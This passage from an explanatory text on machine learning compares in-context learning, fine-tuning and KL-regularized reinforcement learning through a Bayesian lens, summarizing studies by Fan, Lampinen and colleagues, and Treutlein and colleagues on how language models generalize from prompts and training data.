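These results and the account by Bigelow and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning sometimes works by shifting a network's prior over concepts. This is consistent with the two-level model, in which new training data change the weights and, with them, the task prior. The two inferences are therefore connected, but they remain distinct because fine-tuning data affect the response to every later prompt, whereas the evidence in one prompt does not affect the response to the next.

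Wang and colleagues also found that repeating the training with different random seeds gave steering vectors pointing in quite different directions. Several changes to the network can therefore fit the same fine-tuning data, so the data leave the weights uncertain.

### One target for prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The broadest of the unified accounts also covers changes to the weights. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, argues that prompting and several kinds of training approximate a Bayesian target. For prompting, the target is the posterior predictive over tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network on given answers, brings the network's outputs as close as possible to the distribution those answers came from. If the answers were samples from the posterior predictive, prompting and supervised fine-tuning would have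 the same target.

Ordinary fine-tuning data are rarely such samples. A network fine-tuned only on three heads until the loss stops falling will give heads a probability close to 1. The exact two-coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.79 when the same three heads are in its prompt.

Fan also includes reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the reference model gives an output y the probability π_ref(y | x) for the input x, and the output earns a reward r(y | x), the best distribution is proportional to

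π_ref(y | x) exp(r(y | x)/β).

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the log-likelihood. Here β is the strength of the penalty, not the β in the weight posterior. For example, if the reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and β = 1, an answer whose reward is 1 higher than the other's rises to a probability of 0.73. But this "posterior" is over outputs, so it is neither a weight posterior nor a task posterior.

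Fan claims the equivalence only for the targets and the general form of the updates, and notes that learning from a prompt happens in the activations. The experiments compare training methods with one another. On the language model Qwen3-4B, two reinforcement learning methods changed the weights in almost identical directions when the sampled outputs covered the target well (a cosine similarity of 1.000), but not when they covered it badly (0.11 to 0.36). Reward-weighted fine-tuning changed them in a different direction even when coverage was good (0.1 to 0.2). So even methods that both change the weights can share a target and make different updates.

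### The same facts by prompt and by fine-tuning

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared what a language model can do with information in its prompt and with the same information learned through fine-tuning. They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the documents they gave it contained invented facts that could not have been in its earlier training data.

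| Information given | Test | Prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, name before description | find the name from the description | nearly perfect | near zero |
| 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | reverse the comparison | better | worse |
| 69 pairs of statements such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | draw the conclusion | much better | somewhat above chance |
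| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | reversals and deductions | better | above chance on reversals |
| The same articles, with only one fact about a category | everything that follows from that fact | barely better | poor |

The fine-tuned model scored below chance on the celebrities because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during fine-tuning. It had the information but could not use it in the other direction.

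Lampinen and colleagues then asked a model to write out rephrasings and deductions from the documents, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then worked much better, in many cases better than prompting. The additions contained only what already followed from the documents, so ordinary fine-tuning had failed to use evidence that was in its training data.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single Bayesian update, which would give the same answer however the evidence arrived. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, and the invented words may have made prompting harder. Both limits probably make the advantage of prompting look smaller than it is.

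*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on artificial languages defined by exact grammar rules. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, and the two did equally well on strings from outside the training distribution. The methods tended to favour similar strings at first, but became less alike as more examples helped them learn the language better. Two Bayesian learners that differed only in their priors would normally become more alike with more data.

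### Facts inferred during training

Fine-tuning performed better in another set of experiments. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact that no single training document contains. In one task, they gave five real cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city about its distance from, or direction to, other cities at least 2,000 km away. When asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models answered correctly 56% of the time, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning.

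Treutlein and colleagues also gave a model without this fine-tuning up to 200 of the documents in its prompt. This model did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and on three of them it learned essentially nothing.

This does not contradict Lampinen and colleagues, because the amounts of information were very different. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues also chose tasks that would show the effect and did not try to improve the prompts. But examples beyond the first ten barely helped, so the smaller number of documents is probably not the whole explanation.

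Working out the identity of City 50337 is an example of inference over weights. The evidence is the training set, the update happens during training, and the answer stays available in every later prompt. A network that encodes the right city fits all the distances better than one that encodes a different city. The 56% is an average over ten fine-tuned models and several cities, not a posterior probability, and it does not show whether SGD reaches the right answer as often as a weight posterior would.

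Another of their tasks used named coins, with tosses recorded one at a time in the training documents. Telling a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models had to combine evidence from many documents. The models often stated the wrong bias, but those trained on the 0.8 coin gave the answer 0.8 a higher probability than those trained on the 0.7 coin. The researchers could use this difference to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

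In the two-coin example, the bias was a latent task because a new coin was chosen for each sequence. Here the same named coin appears in many documents, so its bias can be learned in training. Which inference an unknown belongs to depends on whether it stays the same across the training data.

In a task that involved both inferences, Treutlein and colleagues picked two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and wrote 6,000 documents, each with three examples of one of the two. Within a document, a model can usually infer the function in context from the first example. The pair of possible functions forms the task prior, which a model can learn only from the training set as a whole. The fine-tuned models predicted the outputs almost perfectly, so they had learned this prior. But when asked to pick the two functions from a list, they did only somewhat better than the baseline. A network can therefore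 use a task prior accurately and still be unable to report it, so asking a model about its prior is a poor substitute for measuring its predictions.
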